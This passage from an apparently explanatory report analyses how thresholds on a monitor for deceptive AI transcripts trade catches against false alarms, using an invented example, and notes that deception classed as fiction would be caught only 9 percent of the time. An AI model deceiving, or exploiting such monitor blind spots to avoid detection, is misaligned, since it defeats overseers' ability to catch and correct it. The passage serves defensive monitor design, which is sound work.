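Reviewing a sample of middle scores takes little work and could catch cases that the threshold misses. In the invented example with 2 percent fiction, 35 percent of subtle deception but only 1.9 percent of harmless traffic scores between 2.33 and 4.0. Reviewing a random tenth of the cases in that range would catch 3.5 percent of subtle deception, compared with the 2.3 percent that scores above the threshold, and would increase false alarms by less than a fifth. These studies did not test this approach, and its benefit depends on how much the groups' scores overlap.

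A typicality check, such as one based on density, could identify transcripts unlike the ones used to set the threshold. These studies did not test this either. Lowering the scores of unusual transcripts would be risky, because real deception is unusual too.

Engineers could instead set a separate threshold for each kind of traffic. If a check identified all the fiction in the example, they could use a threshold of 2.33 for ordinary transcripts and 6.33 for fiction, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent in each group. The monitor would again catch 37 percent of subtle deception in ordinary transcripts. But if the check misclassified a blatantly deceptive transcript as fiction, the monitor would have only a 9 percent chance of catching it.
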